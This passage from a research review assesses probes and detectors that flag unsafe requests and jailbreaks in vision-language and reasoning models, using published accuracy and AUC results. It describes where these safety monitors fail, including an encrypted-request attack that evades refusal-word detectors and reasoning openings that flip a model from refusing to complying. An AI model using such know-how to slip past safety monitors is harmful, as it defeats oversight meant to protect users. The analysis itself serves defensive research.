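| Model | Accuracy, MM-SafetyBench set | AUC, MM-SafetyBench set | Accuracy, VLGuard | AUC, VLGuard |
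|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.04% | 0.998 | 90.30% | 0.500 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 98.58% | 0.999 | 70.92% | 0.911 |
| Qwen-VL | 94.55% | 0.959 | 88.02% | 0.921 |

The high scores on the MM-SafetyBench set add little evidence, because a classifier that saw only the text had an AUC of 0.958 on these requests in the 2024 study. The VLGuard results for MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen-VL are more informative, because an AUC above 0.9 shows that the logits separate the two groups fairly well on a second, independently built dataset. MiniGPT-v2's accuracy is much lower than its AUC suggests, so its threshold was probably in the wrong place, a common problem with so few examples.

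LLaVA's entry for VLGuard combines an accuracy of 90.30% with an AUC of 0.500, which is no better than guessing. The published F1 score of 94.90% suggests two possible explanations. If the probe labelled everything unsafe and 90.30% of the requests really were unsafe, then

F1 = 2 × 0.9030 / (1 + 0.9030) = 0.9490

An accuracy of 90.30% could also mean that the test set contained only unsafe requests and the probe caught 90.30% of them. The AUC would then be undefined, and 0.500 could be a placeholder. The published attack success rate of 9.06% fits this explanation better than one in which the probe flagged everything, because the rate would then be zero. Under either explanation, the accuracy doesn't show that the probe can tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

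### From one dataset to another

The experiments described so far test each probe on the kinds of data it trained on. Wang and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, but only with SASA's change to the model, which replaces an earlier layer's hidden states with a rescaled copy of a later layer's. Probes trained on VLGuard were more than 80% accurate on the MM-SafetyBench set. About half of that set is safe, so flagging everything would be only about 50% accurate. The two datasets also have different origins, which makes it less likely that the same accidental phrases distinguish safe from unsafe requests in both.

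On FigStep, the transferred probes for LLaVA and MiniGPT-v2 were 100% accurate. This is weaker evidence because FigStep contains only attacks, so a probe that flagged every input would also score 100%.

These results can't be assumed to hold for the plain probe, which scored lower on VLGuard even after training on it. In the text-only experiments of *False Sense of Security*, ordinary probes mostly failed on unfamiliar datasets. Whether a plain first-token probe on a vision-language model would transfer any better is still unknown.

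SASA also worked on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5-13B and an 8B version of LLaVA-NeXT. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate fell from 97.20% to zero on MM-SafetyBench and from 82.90% to 8.29% on VLGuard. Because SASA changes the hidden states, these results don't show how well a probe on the unmodified model would have done.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector in use will meet attacks that its developers have never seen. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a detector without showing it any jailbreaks. It reads hidden states from many layers of the model, not the first-token logits, and works in three steps:

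1. At each layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that a request is unsafe. The training data are ordinary questions and openly harmful requests, each with a matching generated picture.
2. The detector keeps the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate and collects their probabilities in a list, S.
3. A small network, trained only on safe requests, compresses this list and tries to rebuild it as Ŝ. The detector flags a request if the error, δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖², is too large.

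The last step treats an attack as an anomaly. The network learns how the probabilities usually vary from layer to layer for safe requests, and it reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly.

Liang and colleagues tested five kinds of attack on three models. Some attacks disguise the request, and others make small calculated changes to the picture's pixels. For comparison, the researchers ran HiddenDetect, which scores hidden states by how strongly they favour refusal words.

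| Model | HiddenDetect, lowest and highest AUC | New detector, average AUC | New detector, average AUC with harder safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.453 and 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.337 and 0.915 | 0.9999 | 0.982 |
| CogVLM | 0.886 and 0.977 | 0.9999 | 0.968 |

The detector worked on attacks that were absent from its training data. Because the researchers trained a new detector for each model, these results don't show that a detector trained on one model would work on another.

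The near-perfect scores depend partly on which safe questions were used. In the main test, these came from SEED-Bench, whose questions about pictures are much like the detector's safe training data. A harder set came from a later version of MM-Vet. On LLaVA, the average error was 0.107 for the harder set, compared with 0.010 for SEED-Bench. Liang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.075 for this model, below the harder set's average. Given the largest error they report, at least about 5% of these harmless questions must have errors above the threshold, and the true share is probably much higher.

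The errors also suggest that the detector sometimes responds more to an attack's format than to the request inside it. One attack, MML, encrypts the harmful content and has the model decrypt it. On LLaVA, the errors for MML all fell between 0.443 and 0.536, although the requests covered many subjects. The errors would probably vary more if the detector were responding mainly to what was requested. Detecting the format helps against this attack, but a harmless puzzle in the same format might also set off the detector.

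On LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect did worse on MML than on any other attack, with AUCs below 0.5. The model has to decrypt an MML request, so it may not yet favour refusal words at the end of the prompt. A first-token probe could have the same weakness, because the model computes the first-token logits before it writes out any decrypted text. The weakness varies between models, since HiddenDetect's AUC on the same attack was 0.913 with CogVLM.

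Results on newer models are similarly mixed. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Scene States*, found that the same kinds of input had the most similar refusal-word readouts in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5-13B. Differences in strength between these kinds of input were statistically significant only in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model has two first tokens, one that starts the reasoning it writes before answering (its chain of thought) and one that starts its visible answer. The logits for the first token of the reasoning depend only on the user's input, but those for the first token of the answer also depend on the reasoning, so a result for one token may not hold for the other.

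Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether text-only reasoning models decide to refuse before they start to reason. They gave four models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. An automatic evaluator scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

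They then compared the spread of the scores for a prompt with the spread for a single chain of thought. Suppose a prompt has two chains, one that always leads to refusal and one that always leads to compliance. The standard deviation is 0.5 across the prompt but 0 within each chain, so the chain determines the outcome. If the prompt determined it, both spreads would be small.

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete. For the prompts that always led to refusal, the model may well have been set to refuse from the start.

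For other prompts, small differences in the opening of the reasoning changed the outcome. Given a request about identity theft, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output nearly always complied when its reasoning began by "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, with an average score of 0.98 over 15 runs. It refused every time when the reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do it. The same openings had nearly the same effect on a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with average scores of 1.00 and 0.13.

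Both runs begin with "Okay, so". They have the same prompt, so their first-token logits are the same, and no probe on those logits could tell which run would end in a refusal. At best, a probe could estimate how often the model refuses that prompt.

Varied answers to the same prompt can severely limit the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, and q is the share of answers that comply, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so 0.43 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. Any classifier that used only the prompt would then be wrong about at least 24% of the answers to such a prompt. These prompts were unusual, since the researchers chose them for their varied outcomes.

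This limit applies to predicting refusals. A request's harmfulness does not change from run to run, so a probe for harm could in principle be right every time. Reasoning models may therefore be useful for separating a harm signal from a refusal signal.

### A refusal signal that falls before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, followed a refusal signal through the reasoning of text-only models. They trained a linear probe on last-layer hidden states from 256 examples of refusals and ordinary answers, then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

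In models with weak safety training, the probe's score rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, but dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that ends it. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in related models that usually refuse. Models that did well on safety tests, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

Yin and colleagues take the high scores to mean that the model recognises the harm and intends to refuse. But the refusals in the training data came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A probe could separate these by subject alone. Its score might then stay high during the reasoning just because the model is still writing about something dangerous.

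Their interventions are better evidence that the drop matters. Disabling a small set of attention heads that lowered the probe's score at the closing marker reduced attack success rates to below 10% in poorly aligned models. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

The position of the drop matters for first-token probes because a model computes the first-token logits of its visible answer at the end of the closing marker. By the argument in the second section, a probe on the last hidden state there is nearly equivalent to a probe on those logits. A probe that worked well during the reasoning could therefore fail at the first token of the answer. A new probe trained at that position might still succeed, because a drop in one probe's score does not show that the information is gone.

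The two studies show why the findings for LLaVA can't be assumed to hold for reasoning models. Neither study trained a probe on the first-token logits or used images, so they don't show how such a probe would perform.

### Sound, video and other languages

None of the experiments above tested a first-token probe on sound or video, or compared its performance across languages. The output layer works the same way for any input, so researchers could train a probe on any model that turns sound or video into vectors for a language model. It is less clear whether a probe trained on still images would also work on sound or video.

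The findings may not carry over to video. In the experiments described in the first section, attaching a blank image made some models more cautious and others less so, and adding a soundtrack could have similarly unpredictable effects. The danger in a video may also depend on the order of events, which plays no part in training a probe on single pictures. A good test would show the same frames in two orders, only one of them dangerous.

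The opening words of a response change with the language. A probe that relies on "Sorry" would miss a refusal that begins with "Désolé", unless the logits of the two words rise together. A probe that relies on the meaning of the request might transfer better, so comparing results across languages would also help show what a probe has learned.

### Which claim each result supports

| Setting | Evidence | New probe or transfer? |
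|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, up to 34B | Zhao and colleagues: AUC on unsafe requests 0.248 to 0.628 above the models' own readouts | New probe |
| Cobra, a state space model | Zhao and colleagues: AUC of 0.935 on unsafe requests, slightly below a text-only classifier | New probe |
| VLGuard, with mixed training data | Wang and colleagues: accuracy of 59.19% to 86.76% | New probe, with uneven results |
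| VLGuard's own safe and unsafe requests | Wang and colleagues: AUC above 0.9 on two models, with an unreliable entry for LLaVA | New probe |
| From VLGuard to MM-SafetyBench | Wang and colleagues: accuracy above 80%, with modified hidden states | Transfer, but not for the plain probe |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Liang and colleagues: average AUC of 0.968 to 0.9999, using hidden states from many layers | Transfer across attacks, but not for first-token logits |
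| From one model to another | No test in these studies | Neither |
| Reasoning models | Yamaguchi and colleagues and Yin and colleagues: text-only, without a probe on first-token logits | Neither |
| Sound, video and other languages | No test in these studies | Neither |
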